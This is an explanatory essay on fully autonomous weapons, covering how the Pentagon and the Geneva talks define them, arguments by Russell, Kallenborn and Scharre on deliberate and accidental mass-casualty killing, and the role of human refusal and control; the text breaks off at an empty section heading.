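# Fully autonomous weapons, the risk of mass-casualty killing, and human control

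## What counts as a fully autonomous weapon

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets with no further human decision after a person switches it on. Governments, engineers and campaigners disagree about whether such weapons increase the risk of mass deaths, whether deliberate or accidental, and which forms of human control would lower that risk.

They also disagree about which weapons the phrase covers. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, there is no universally accepted definition or benchmark for deciding whether a machine qualifies. The most cited definition is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the policy on autonomy in American weapons. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update in June 2026, but the department does not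 appear to have published one, so the 2023 wording is still the one to use.

### Who does what in an attack

In most attacks with guided weapons, a person or machine has to find an object, identify it (as a tank rather than a tractor, for example), select it as the target, decide to attack it, and strike. Armed forces call this sequence a kill chain and divide it up in various ways. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) uses an American version with six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Software has long done some of this work in weapons that nobody calls autonomous. The Pentagon categorizes weapons mainly by who or what selects the target.

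In a **semi-autonomous weapon**, a human operator selects the individual target or "specific target group", and the weapon attacks only that. Software may still find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank them, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

An **autonomous weapon**, once active, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it, and each use of force against one target or group is an engagement. These weapons are commonly called "fully autonomous", though the Pentagon's term leaves out "fully".

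An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon** also counts as autonomous because it selects and attacks targets by itself. Its design lets a human watch and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The attack goes ahead unless someone stops it, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon doesn't attack until someone chooses a target.

| Step | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised | Fully autonomous, no supervisor |
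|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Person or software | Software | Software |
| Identify | Person, often with software's help | Software | Software |
| Select | Person | Software | Software |
| Decide | Person | Attack proceeds unless a person stops it | Attack proceeds |
| Strike | Weapon | Weapon, though a person may break it off | Weapon |
| Human's place | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |

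"Select" and "decide" are shorthand when applied to machines. A weapon "selects" a target when its sensor data match a description that people gave it earlier. Lundgren and Wood argue that machines only execute processes and never make decisions in a sense that matters to law or ethics.

The bottom row of the table lists the terms that academics and journalists tend to prefer. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches a human "in the loop" roughly to the semi-autonomous category and a human "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one. But writers use these phrases loosely. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) illustrates "on the loop" with a self-aiming rifle that times its own shot at a target a person has chosen. That rifle is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions, which would put the human "in the loop." The same entry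 treats the difference between "on" and "out of" the loop as a matter of degree, since somebody can usually switch the machine off.

### Four test cases

The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles in the last seconds before they would hit the ship. It fits the operator-supervised category because the crew can stop it, and the directive makes a special allowance for supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against very fast or very numerous attacks. But *Warfare* classifies Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome rocket interceptor as out of the loop, because no human can monitor and react at anywhere near the machine's speed.

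Both descriptions are accurate. The Pentagon classifies the gun by what its design permits an operator to do, and *Warfare* classifies it by what an operator could do in the time available. The difference matters little while the targets are incoming missiles. It would matter much more if an army used the same arrangement for weapons that fire at vehicles or people, because weapons classified as "supervised" would then have a human operator who could rarely step in soon enough.

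The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. It homes in on the emissions of enemy radars. People choose the area and the kind of target, but nobody chooses the particular radar. Just Security calls the Harpy "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The Pentagon directive's glossary supports a firmer answer, because it counts a particular formation of tanks as a specific target group but not a type of target, such as a model of tank, and "enemy radars" is a type.

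Diplomats in Geneva have reached the same conclusion. They negotiate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty forum that discusses autonomous weapons and decides by consensus. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft by the forum's expert group, allowed a weapon to count as autonomous even if a human had set the parameters of its targets. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Shortly before the adoption, according to a UN transcript, he said for the record that the definition covers a system that itself picks objects from within a class.

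Some scholars think this definition is too broad. Lundgren and Wood call it the "standard" view and note that it includes anti-radar missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines. Some of these weapons are decades old, and many use nothing now called AI. (The Pentagon excludes mines from its directive.) Lundgren and Wood contrast this view with "demanding" ones, which reserve the word "autonomous" for more sophisticated machines. Their main example is a 2022 definition by Taddeo and Blanchard, which requires an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, and that may also be able to change the rules governing those changes. Some governments have also adopted narrow definitions, which makes it easier for them to declare that they own no such weapons.

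Lundgren and Wood object that a weapon that rewrites its own programming could never pass the legal review required of every new weapon, so requiring that ability in the definition settles the case for a ban in advance. This is slightly overstated, because Taddeo and Blanchard make rule-changing optional, and a weapon can change its internal state, for instance from searching to tracking, without learning anything. But the standard view is still better for thinking about mass killing, because a simple machine that picks its own targets can pick the wrong ones. Adopting this broader definition also need not mean prohibiting every weapon it covers, a point several delegations stressed at the September 2025 Geneva session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

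Radio jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot, and one response is software that lets the drone finish the attack alone. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses this "last mile targeting" separately from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement. Whether the software makes a drone fully autonomous depends first on whether a person selected the target before the link failed. If the pilot marks a truck, the link fails, and the drone keeps pursuing that truck, the drone is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. If the link fails first and the drone then searches for a truck and attacks the one it finds, it has acted as an autonomous weapon because nobody selected that truck.

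Some weapons are hard to classify. Certain munitions fly towards a target that their sensor cannot yet detect, then lock on when they get close. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if they rely on procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the chosen target is in the sensor's view when it switches on. Their classification therefore depends partly on a probability, which will be high over an empty road and lower over a busy one. Just Security gives a harder example, in which a brigade launches a swarm of uncrewed weapons that coordinate with one another without a person steering each one. The swarm targets a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. The directive leaves it unclear whether the swarm may now hunt them one at a time as members of the group that a commander approved.

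A deeper dispute is whether autonomy depends on what a weapon can do or on how people intend to use it. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is "intended" to do. A drone that can choose its own targets, but whose operators are ordered not to let it, appears to meet both definitions. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, which could plausibly run a whole mission on its own, although an operator reportedly makes the final decision on each target. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on whether people choose to let it act alone. The chair in Geneva recorded a different understanding, that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole CCW definition and that neither the weapon's purpose nor its primary function matters.

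A drone like this could therefore count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's approach and as a lethal autonomous weapon under the Geneva approach. The Pentagon's approach better describes how a force fights today, but the Geneva approach is more useful for judging what could go wrong, because a commander can change an order or a software setting much faster than anyone can build a new fleet.

Lundgren and Wood would rather not search for a single definition. They start with a machine-based weapon that can "identify, select, and engage targets without contemporaneous human input" when it works properly, then add terms for details such as the level of autonomy, the functions it applies to and the kind of target. The drone that keeps following the truck its pilot chose would be autonomous in tracking and striking, but not in finding or selecting. That describes the drone better than any of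 the Pentagon's labels, although a treaty or an approval rule would still need a yes-or-no test for whether a weapon is covered.

A **decision-support system** is software that proposes targets or attacks to people, who formally decide. It might search satellite images, drone video and intercepted calls and list suggested targets. An officer approves one, and a crew attacks it with an ordinary missile. No weapon in this sequence is autonomous. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, and it allows the software in semi-autonomous weapons to cue and rank targets.

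People disagree about whether approving a proposal amounts to selecting a target. Wood and colleagues, who trace such systems back to the 1970s, summarize the main concerns. The way the software frames a choice may displace careful judgment and encourage automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence that should make them doubt it. Some critics conclude that the software can undermine meaningful human control, the real and informed control over each use of force that campaigners and many states demand.

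Wood and colleagues also warn that a criticism of one kind of military AI will not always apply to another, and on classification they are right. Decision support falls outside the class of fully autonomous weapons because an officer can refuse its proposals, a safeguard that a radar-hunting drone lacks once it is in the air. The strength of that safeguard depends on whether the officer has the time and independent information to refuse. Without them, the human selects the target in name only. Decision support can still contribute to mass killing, since software that lengthens the list of approved targets can multiply strikes without any change to the weapons. The Pentagon's categories may also fit less well as the technology changes. Just Security finds no clear place in them for AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders, and expects that autonomy may come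 to lie more in networks of machines than in any single weapon.

### How far such weapons are in use

At the end of 2026, armed forces have weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, and more are coming. The International Committee of the Red Cross briefing *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls autonomous weapons "already a reality", and Asia Times reported in September that one-way attack drones can choose their targets. It is much less certain how often armies use offensive weapons without a person selecting the target. Just Security knew of no reports that American forces had fielded offensive fully autonomous weapons, and of no official statement ruling it out. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons go through its review process, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise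 autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

### Deliberate and accidental mass killing

Mass-casualty killing here means killing hundreds of people or more in one attack or a connected series of attacks. The threshold is a convention, but it excludes most attacks that a single small drone could carry out. Deaths on this scale generally require a very destructive weapon, many weapons, or engagements that repeat many times before anyone stops them.

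Mass-casualty killing with fully autonomous weapons can be deliberate or unintended. In a deliberate killing, a government, commander or armed group sends weapons against people it wants dead, and the weapons work as instructed. In an unintended one, weapons attack people whom no commander meant to attack, or a strike on a military target kills far more bystanders than anyone expected. The Pentagon calls this an "unintended engagement", and the causes of failure it lists include coding errors, jamming, decoys, enemy cyber-attacks and human error. A killing by a hacked weapon can fit both categories, because the intruder may intend a massacre that the owner does not.

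The distinction between accidental and deliberate killing matters because a measure that helps prevent one may do nothing to prevent the other. Testing and reliable software make accidents less likely, but they don't protect against an order to kill civilians, which a more reliable weapon would carry out more thoroughly. A stop button may not help either, since the person who gave the order may also control the button. Measures against deliberate killing include restricting who can have the weapons, outlawing some types altogether, or requiring enough people for each attack that some of them might refuse. Rules about who may own a weapon, however, don't fix software faults in the weapons of a careful and law-abiding army.

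Several proposals in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) address one route or the other, though the paper does not sort them by intent. To guard against unforeseen effects, the ICRC supports a prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, along with testing in realistic and varied conditions. It would also limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be back in civilian service by the time a weapon strikes it, which is unlikely to happen with a tank.

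The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is relevant to both accidental and deliberate mass killing. The ICRC bases its case partly on the risk that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse such weapons, including for crime and terrorism. It also finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which the weapons would not put civilians, or wounded and surrendering soldiers, at significant risk, even when used by a force that intends to obey the law. The ban would protect against accidents to the extent that law-abiding armies followed it, but it would protect against a deliberate massacre only if it also kept the weapons from people willing to break it.

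## The view that autonomy lets a few people kill very many

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, worries less about autonomous weapons that malfunction than about ones that work. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), he calls the long argument over targeting accuracy a diversion from a larger danger, which is that the weapons would let very few people kill very many on purpose. His reasoning has four steps:

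1. Weapons that people steer or aim need people roughly in proportion to the number in use.
2. Weapons that find and attack targets by themselves do not.
3. Such weapons can be cheap and small enough for one owner to have a great many.
4. A small group could therefore kill on a scale that only states can manage today.

### People per weapon

Remotely piloted weapons need many staff. Russell said on the podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021) that he had heard of up to 15 people for each large military drone, counting launch, maintenance, navigation and targeting. The Future of Life Institute, which produces the podcast, is a non-profit that campaigns against autonomous weapons. Even a small quadcopter needs one pilot. Rifles also need people to fire them, and Jones points out in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped* (2021) that an army that buys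 twice as many guns can't do twice as much harm unless it also recruits twice as many soldiers.

Software can do more work without a matching increase in staff. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Russell said that if machines do the killing, "you can have as much death as you want". He compared this to Google, which serves a billion customers without a billion employees and buys more computers when it needs them.

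The claim about staffing is true of weapons that kill one person or a few at a time, but not of all bombs. One aircraft killed tens of thousands of people at Hiroshima, although it took a national weapons programme to make that possible. Landmines are a closer comparison, because they already kill without anyone choosing the victim. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, recalled on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2020) that armies scattered mines from the air and left millions around the world. Mines have killed enormous numbers of people, but slowly and in scattered places, because a mine kills only when somebody steps on it. A weapon that moves and searches could do its killing in hours.

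Autonomy also replaces only the pilots. People still have to buy, store, maintain, transport and launch the weapons, and that work grows with the arsenal, though more slowly than the number of pilots would.

Russell himself told Crowder that anyone with a few dozen drones might as well fly them by hand, and that autonomy becomes necessary only in an attack with tens of thousands. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022), an article for the World Economic Forum, he expects home-made weapons to raise the death toll of terrorist atrocities from tens to hundreds, whether the weapons are autonomous or remotely piloted. Hundreds of deaths would be a mass-casualty killing, so on his estimate terrorists could carry one out without autonomy. He thinks autonomy makes possible swarms that could cause tens of thousands of casualties and eventually millions.

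No one has publicly shown control of lethal weapons on that scale. In 2016 the US military released 103 small unarmed drones from three fighter jets. By 2022 companies were flying more than 3,000 drones at once in light shows, but a central computer directs those drones and they don't search for anything. Russell said in 2021 that he knew of no demonstration of 10,000 drones fighting as one unit, and guessed that a crash programme could produce one in under two years. Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that the tens of thousands of drones at the front in Ukraine were mostly under remote control and did not really cooperate. He expects swarm warfare to arrive over several decades.

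That is slower than Russell feared, though his guess assumed a crash programme that no government has announced. It also matters less for massacres than for battles. Scharre says 10,000 drones that work together would be far more effective in war than 10,000 that each find their own target, but Russell's argument about staffing requires only drones that can each find their own target.

### A million weapons in one container

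In both of his 2022 articles, Russell wrote that a standard shipping container could hold a million small autonomous weapons. A 20-foot container has a volume of about 33 cubic metres, which would give each weapon about 33 cubic centimetres, or a cube a little over 3 cm on a side. Russell had in mind devices "only a few centimetres in diameter", so a million would fit if the container held nothing else, not even packaging. A 40-foot container would give each device about twice the space.

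But those devices were a prediction. According to the World Economic Forum article, a drone able to carry the computing and power for full autonomy was then about 50 cm across. Russell gives only the width, but if we assume such a drone is 15 cm tall, it fills a box of 37,500 cubic centimetres. About 880 would fit in the container, so a million would need some 1,100 containers. A government could manage that, but it is hard to see how a handful of people could do it in secret.

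By 2026 drones had shrunk, but apparently not to the size Russell predicted. According to *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* (2026), some reconnaissance drones at the front are already fist-sized, and some semi-autonomous weapons there can already track people. The essay treats a drone that combines the two as still to come. A fist fills about 350 cubic centimetres, so roughly 90,000 drones of that size would fit in a container.

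DroneXL (2026) reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has asked companies for containers that can store, launch and recover drone swarms on command. The US Army also has a programme to buy cheap drones in bulk. Neither project involves close to a million weapons, and people may still choose the targets of a swarm launched on command.

The argument would also hold with a figure far smaller than the famous one. If a third of the 880 larger machines each killed one person, nearly 300 people would die. The container calculation is therefore weak evidence for the prediction of a million deaths from a single truck, but better evidence that a well-funded organisation could kill hundreds or thousands.

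### Choosing victims, sparing buildings and hiding the attacker

Russell argues that autonomous weapons would also be selective. His example is a swarm that could kill all the males aged 12 to 60 in a city, or all the members of an ethnic or religious group. War on the Rocks quotes Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describing a weapon that could "selectively kill only a prescribed category of people" and leave everyone and everything else unharmed.

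How well this would work depends on the category. Software can estimate a person's sex and approximate age from an image. It cannot detect religion except through dress, and often cannot detect ethnicity either. At roadblocks in Rwanda in 1994, killers checked identity cards that stated ethnicity. Jones adds that facial recognition makes more mistakes with women and people of colour. These errors would offer little protection, because people who set out to destroy a group may not mind killing others by mistake.

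A nuclear explosion is unmistakable and ruins territory that the attacker may want, while autonomous weapons would leave the city standing. Russell notes that deaths from autonomous weapons could rise from ten to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing any line that everyone recognises. Foreign governments would then have no clear moment at which to intervene. This point is sound and does not depend on any advance in technology, but it also applies to artillery and rifles, and outside powers have often been slow to respond to massacres carried out with those weapons.

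The claim that autonomous weapons would hide the attacker is stronger for single murders than for mass killings. An autonomous drone needs no radio link that investigators could trace to a pilot, so Russell expects remote assassination to become a bigger problem. Tegmark told TNW (2021) that drug cartels would prefer such weapons because their killers would no longer get caught. An attack with thousands of drones, however, requires purchases, warehouses and transport, and leaves wreckage over a wide area. Russell wants drone makers to verify their customers' identities and intelligence agencies to watch for people who accumulate components in bulk, and these measures could work only if a large attack were fairly hard to hide.

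### Whether a swarm is a weapon of mass destruction

Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare and terrorism, wrote an article about armed, fully autonomous drone swarms for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He wants governments to put the most dangerous swarms in the same category as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

One of Kallenborn's reasons is that the harm swarms can do has no upper limit. Whatever number of casualties a government sets as the threshold for mass destruction, the owner of a swarm can pass it by adding drones. As an example of how fast the numbers can grow, he cites Intel's displays, which went from 100 drones in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018. His other reason is that the swarms would be indiscriminate. He argues that a very large swarm is beyond human control, and that software can't reliably tell a fighting soldier from a wounded one, or a combatant from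 a civilian, in the confusion of a battlefield.

The label would have legal consequences. The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty restrict where states may place weapons of mass destruction, but do not define the term precisely. Governments could also extend export controls to swarms and make the agencies that already deal with chemical and nuclear arms responsible for them. On the 2021 podcast, Kallenborn suggested amending UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to pass laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups.

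Russell said on the same podcast that he had met a lot of resistance from people who reserve the term for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Kallenborn concedes that the term is vague and open to political abuse. One review he cites found 20 definitions within the US government alone. He also grants that the harm a swarm could do depends heavily on the defences it meets, and that there are few cases to judge from. The closest case he could find was an attack on a Russian base in Syria in January 2018 with about a dozen crude drones. Russia said it had defeated them, a rebel group claimed to have destroyed a $400 million missile launcher, and there was little evidence for either account.

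A bigger problem with Kallenborn's case is that anyone who fires enough conventional shells can also pass a casualty threshold. Artillery differs from a swarm mainly in that every gun needs a crew. His argument about scale therefore depends on Russell's argument that autonomy lets a few people kill very many, and it fails for any swarm that needs a large staff.

Swarms could be indiscriminate, as he argues, and still pick out victims by group, as Russell claims. Their software might be able to find adult men but be far too crude to recognise that one of them is surrendering. No army could lawfully use such a weapon in a city, but it would be adequate for someone planning a massacre.

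The label also suits small weapons better than large ones. Kallenborn doubts that swarms of tanks or artillery would spread much beyond the stronger military powers, and he thinks swarms at sea could more easily recognise warships. Russell told Breaking Defense, in *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*, that autonomous tanks did not worry him much because a tank costs about $9 million and there are far cheaper ways to flatten a city.

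For that reason Russell has considered a narrower treaty that would ban only small anti-personnel weapons. His model is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which outlawed exploding projectiles under 400 grams. He would still prefer a total ban, because agreeing to a partial one means conceding that machines may decide whom to kill, and it gives manufacturers a reason to push against the limit. But a size limit is easier to inspect for than Kallenborn's category, because inspectors can weigh a weapon, while full autonomy, as Kallenborn says, exists mostly in code.

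### The "Slaughterbots" exchange

Most people who know Russell's argument know it from *Slaughterbots*, a film he made with money from the Future of Life Institute. It premiered at the Geneva talks in November 2017. The film opens with the head of a fictional arms company demonstrating a tiny drone that recognises faces and kills, and boasting that $25 million worth could wipe out half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against members of the US Congress and university students.

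Scharre, who worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, replied the next month in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He accepted that the technology existed but rejected four assumptions about how people would behave: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could carry out large coordinated attacks. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes all four in full. Russell, with Tegmark and two others, answered in January 2018 in *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'*.

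Scharre wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure and that "something as simple as chicken wire" would stop the drones in the film. Russell and his co-authors responded by citing the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. They argued that Britain had every reason to find a defence, but that after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties its countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective.

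The example is less one-sided than they suggest. British fighters had done much better against daylight raids in the summer of 1940, which helped persuade the Germans to fly at night. The Blitz killed about 43,000 civilians, roughly one per sortie, even though a bomber could carry a ton or more of explosives. Shelters, blackouts and evacuation kept people alive when the guns and fighters failed. A population that expected drone attacks would presumably adapt too.

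Defences may work less well against a surprise attack. Breaking Defense suggested that a mass drone attack might succeed only once, as the hijackings of 11 September 2001 did, but one success could kill thousands. Cities are also harder to protect than bases. In *'Slaughterbots' and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems*, Weaver (2017) wrote that the Pentagon was funding defences for military convoys, but nobody was doing equivalent work for places where police can't fire lasers or bullets and a million-dollar system is too expensive. Weaver was a computer security researcher who ran a small drone company and had no part in the film. Scharre is probably right that defences would blunt a long campaign, but he gives less reason to think they would stop the first attack on an unprepared city.

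Scharre doubted that governments would build such weapons in bulk. Russell and colleagues replied that one small anti-personnel drone, the American Switchblade, was already in mass production, although it needed a human operator. Armies now buy small lethal drones in very large numbers, which supports Russell's side on this question. They buy them to fight other armies, so Scharre can still say that no government is known to have stockpiled them for use against a population. But much the same factories could make drones for either purpose.

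Scharre argued that governments can keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, but that nothing can stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, just as nothing stops them from driving cars into crowds. These claims are consistent if the crude weapons are few. They also raise the question of how much autonomy would add to what a killer can already do with a car.

Russell answers by pointing to the number of weapons a group could buy. He and his co-authors predicted that mass-produced drones would cost less than AK-47 rifles, and calculated that the Islamic State's 2015 budget of about $2 billion could have bought millions of them. At $1,000 each, it would have bought two million if the group had spent money on nothing else and found a seller. Russell thinks sellers would appear. He said in 2021 that some 75 million Kalashnikovs were in private hands, and Turkish-made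 Kargu attack drones reached armed groups in Libya despite a UN arms embargo.

Money alone does not guarantee success. Kallenborn's example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, which had perhaps a billion dollars but failed badly at making biological weapons. Russell replied that no company sells biological weapons, whereas several already advertise autonomous ones, so a terrorist group could buy autonomous weapons even if it could not make them.

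By then the two sides had come quite close to agreeing. Russell told Breaking Defense that the real barrier was mass production, and that no inspector could catch everyone who built a few drones. In his last contribution, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre predicted larger drone attacks by non-state groups, with more autonomy and eventually swarming, but did not expect them to reach the scale of mass destruction. According to CNAS's summary of the article, he described the remaining disagreement as being as much about politics and institutions as about engineering.

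Russell's first two steps hold despite the dispute. Piloted weapons need people in proportion to their number, and autonomy removes that requirement, though not the need for other staff. His third step is only partly established. Small drones are cheap, but nobody appears to have demonstrated a lethal autonomous one a few centimetres wide. The conclusion about small groups holds only if somebody else mass-produces the weapons and fails to keep track of them. That could happen, and a treaty against mass production would make it less likely. Russell compares such a treaty to the ban on chemical weapons, which hardly anyone now makes in quantity although the recipes are public.

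The conclusion is stronger for governments, to whom Scharre's objections barely apply. A state can build its own weapons, doesn't have to hide the factory, and can attack people who have no defences.

### Whether killers refuse

States, however, have already carried out enormous massacres with human soldiers. Autonomy would make the greatest difference to a government whose soldiers might not obey.

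When Human Rights Watch asked Russell to join its campaign in 2013, its letter called human compassion "an important check on the killing of civilians". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has extended this into an argument about political power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) introduced his essay "The Adolescence of Technology" that January. According to The Decoder, his main concern about autonomous weapons is too few "fingers on the button", which would let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Business Today (2026) reported that in March he said soldiers can question or refuse unlawful orders, and that badly handled technology could in theory give one leader command of 10 million drones. The number is an illustration, not a forecast, and Amodei also believes the weapons have legitimate uses in defending democracies.

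Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop the same idea in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that people who seize power have always needed others to help them, and that AI systems that could replace soldiers and officials would remove that need. The paper is about coups, but the reasoning also applies to massacres if massacres do depend on large numbers of people who could refuse.

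Some mass killings have required many participants. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated in 2004 that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide. Other estimates range from tens of thousands to millions, depending largely on whom they count. The killers murdered at least 500,000 people, and perhaps 800,000, in about 100 days. On Straus's figures, that is between two and five victims for each participant. Organisers had to mobilise a significant share of the country's men, which a force of autonomous weapons could have made unnecessary.

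Other massacres needed far fewer people. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of fewer than 500 mostly middle-aged men. They shot at least 38,000 Jews in occupied Poland and forced 45,000 more onto trains to the Treblinka death camp, or more than 160 victims per man.

Browning's study is also the best-known evidence on refusal. Before the battalion's first massacre, at Józefów in July 1942, its commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel able to take part. About a dozen accepted. More dropped out once the shooting began, and Browning estimates that between 10% and 20% of the men assigned to the firing squads avoided it. The others were still enough to kill some 1,500 people that day.

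Refusal has worked better when governments turned their forces on their own citizens. Scharre, despite his doubts about *Slaughterbots*, called refusal one of the last checks on dictators and said on the institute's 2020 podcast that autonomous weapons could remove it. He recalled that when the communist governments of eastern Europe fell, some security forces would not shoot people they regarded as friends and family. He also gave the counterexample of Beijing in 1989, where Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square. One general there, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops into the city, but the army replaced him and went in.

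These cases suggest that refusal protects people when a large part of the force refuses, which is most likely when soldiers identify with the crowd in front of them. Refusal has done much less to protect minorities and foreign populations whom the killers had learned to despise. Machines that always obey would therefore increase the danger most for citizens facing their own government. In a genocide like Rwanda's, where recruits were plentiful, the weapons would mainly save labour and time.

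A ruler with a drone army would still depend on technicians, suppliers and commanders. They could refuse too, but most would work far from the victims, and many would have finished their jobs before anyone gave the order to kill.

One reason to be cautious about this view is that the army Amodei describes does not exist. Most of the drones that Scharre described in Ukraine in late 2025 still had a human pilot, who could in principle refuse to attack. The Decoder notes that critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuse Anthropic of exaggerating risks to obtain regulation that would hurt its competitors. This objection is weaker because it concerns Anthropic's motive, and Scharre, who had no AI company to promote, reached the same view of dictators six years earlier.

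## The view that autonomous weapons could kill many people by accident

Russell's argument is about weapons that kill the people their owners intend to kill. Scharre, who thought *Slaughterbots* exaggerated the threat from terrorists, had earlier described the danger that a careful army's weapons could fail even if they nearly always work properly. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he assumes that such weapons can obey the laws of war under most conditions, and asks how much harm they could do when they fail.

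Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a weapon could do between the moment it starts to go wrong and the moment a person can correct it. It depends on the warhead, the number of shots, the speed of attack, the weapon's range and how soon somebody notices the problem. Scharre compares the Harpy with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has picked out, while the Harpy can spend more than two and a half hours searching for one. If both had the same fault in their recognition software, the Harpy would have far more time and a larger area in which to find a wrong target, though it could still hit only one. A reusable drone with several missiles could repeat the mistake until it ran out of missiles.

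If a person had to approve each shot, the first mistake might still happen, but the person could refuse to repeat it. Scharre's case against full autonomy depends on this chance to stop repeated mistakes. It does not require machines to make more mistakes than soldiers, and he accepts that they may make fewer.

### How one fault could spread

Suppose an army trains drones to recognise military trucks, tests them at home, and then launches a thousand of them in a country where farmers drive trucks of a similar shape.

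An autonomous weapon could pass its tests and still fail in combat, because modern recognition software learns from examples and does worse on scenes that differ from them. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an American group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal attacks, describes a case from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in aerial imagery. Maven's training images came mainly from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Americans tried to use it to follow refugee movements in Ukraine at the start of the Russian invasion, it was not much use until they added satellite images of Ukraine. ARI takes this story from a podcast interview and gives no error rates, so it is weak evidence about how often such software fails. It does show that a well-funded programme can be unready for a country where nobody had planned to use it. Maven's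 users noticed the problem and had time to fix it, but the operators of a drone already in flight might not.

More testing would help, and the Pentagon's directive requires realistic tests, but testers can check only the conditions they think of. Scharre recalls eight F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down when they crossed the International Date Line on their first Pacific deployment. No test had revealed that crossing the line would affect the software, though everybody knew the line was there.

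An enemy has good reason to look for flaws that the testers missed. ARI cites experiments in which a few pieces of tape made image-recognition software mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. It also warns that someone who tampered with the training data could cause a weapon to classify civilian vehicles as military ones. The road sign experiments show that such tricks are possible, but not how often an enemy could make them work against a moving drone with several sensors.

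In the example, all thousand drones run the same software, so if one misidentifies a truck, the others probably will too. Human mistakes vary more, and Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make precisely the same mistake. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who left Google over its military work, has also warned that these weapons could cause large-scale accidents.

Suppose an officer sees a burning farm truck on a video feed and orders the drones home, but jamming has cut the radio link. The drones will then follow whichever setting the army chose before launch. Scharre describes three settings. A "fail-safe" drone attacks only targets that a person has already approved. A "fail-dangerous" drone may also use limited force to defend itself. A "fail-deadly" drone goes on finding and attacking new targets, and only with this setting would the drones keep hunting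 trucks. Jamming is also the best military reason for choosing the fail-deadly setting. ARI points out that autonomy is most useful to an army when nobody can step in.

Even with a working link, the attack might be over before anyone understood it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the first rush of failures and automatic responses took 13 seconds, but the operators needed two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open. Officers watching a thousand drones might have only minutes to work out that the burning trucks were a pattern and not a few isolated errors.

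A massacre would require most of these failures to happen together, which is much less likely than any one of them. But the failures can share a cause. An enemy's electronic attack, for example, might confuse the drones' sensors and cut their links at the same time.

### The same average with a different worst case

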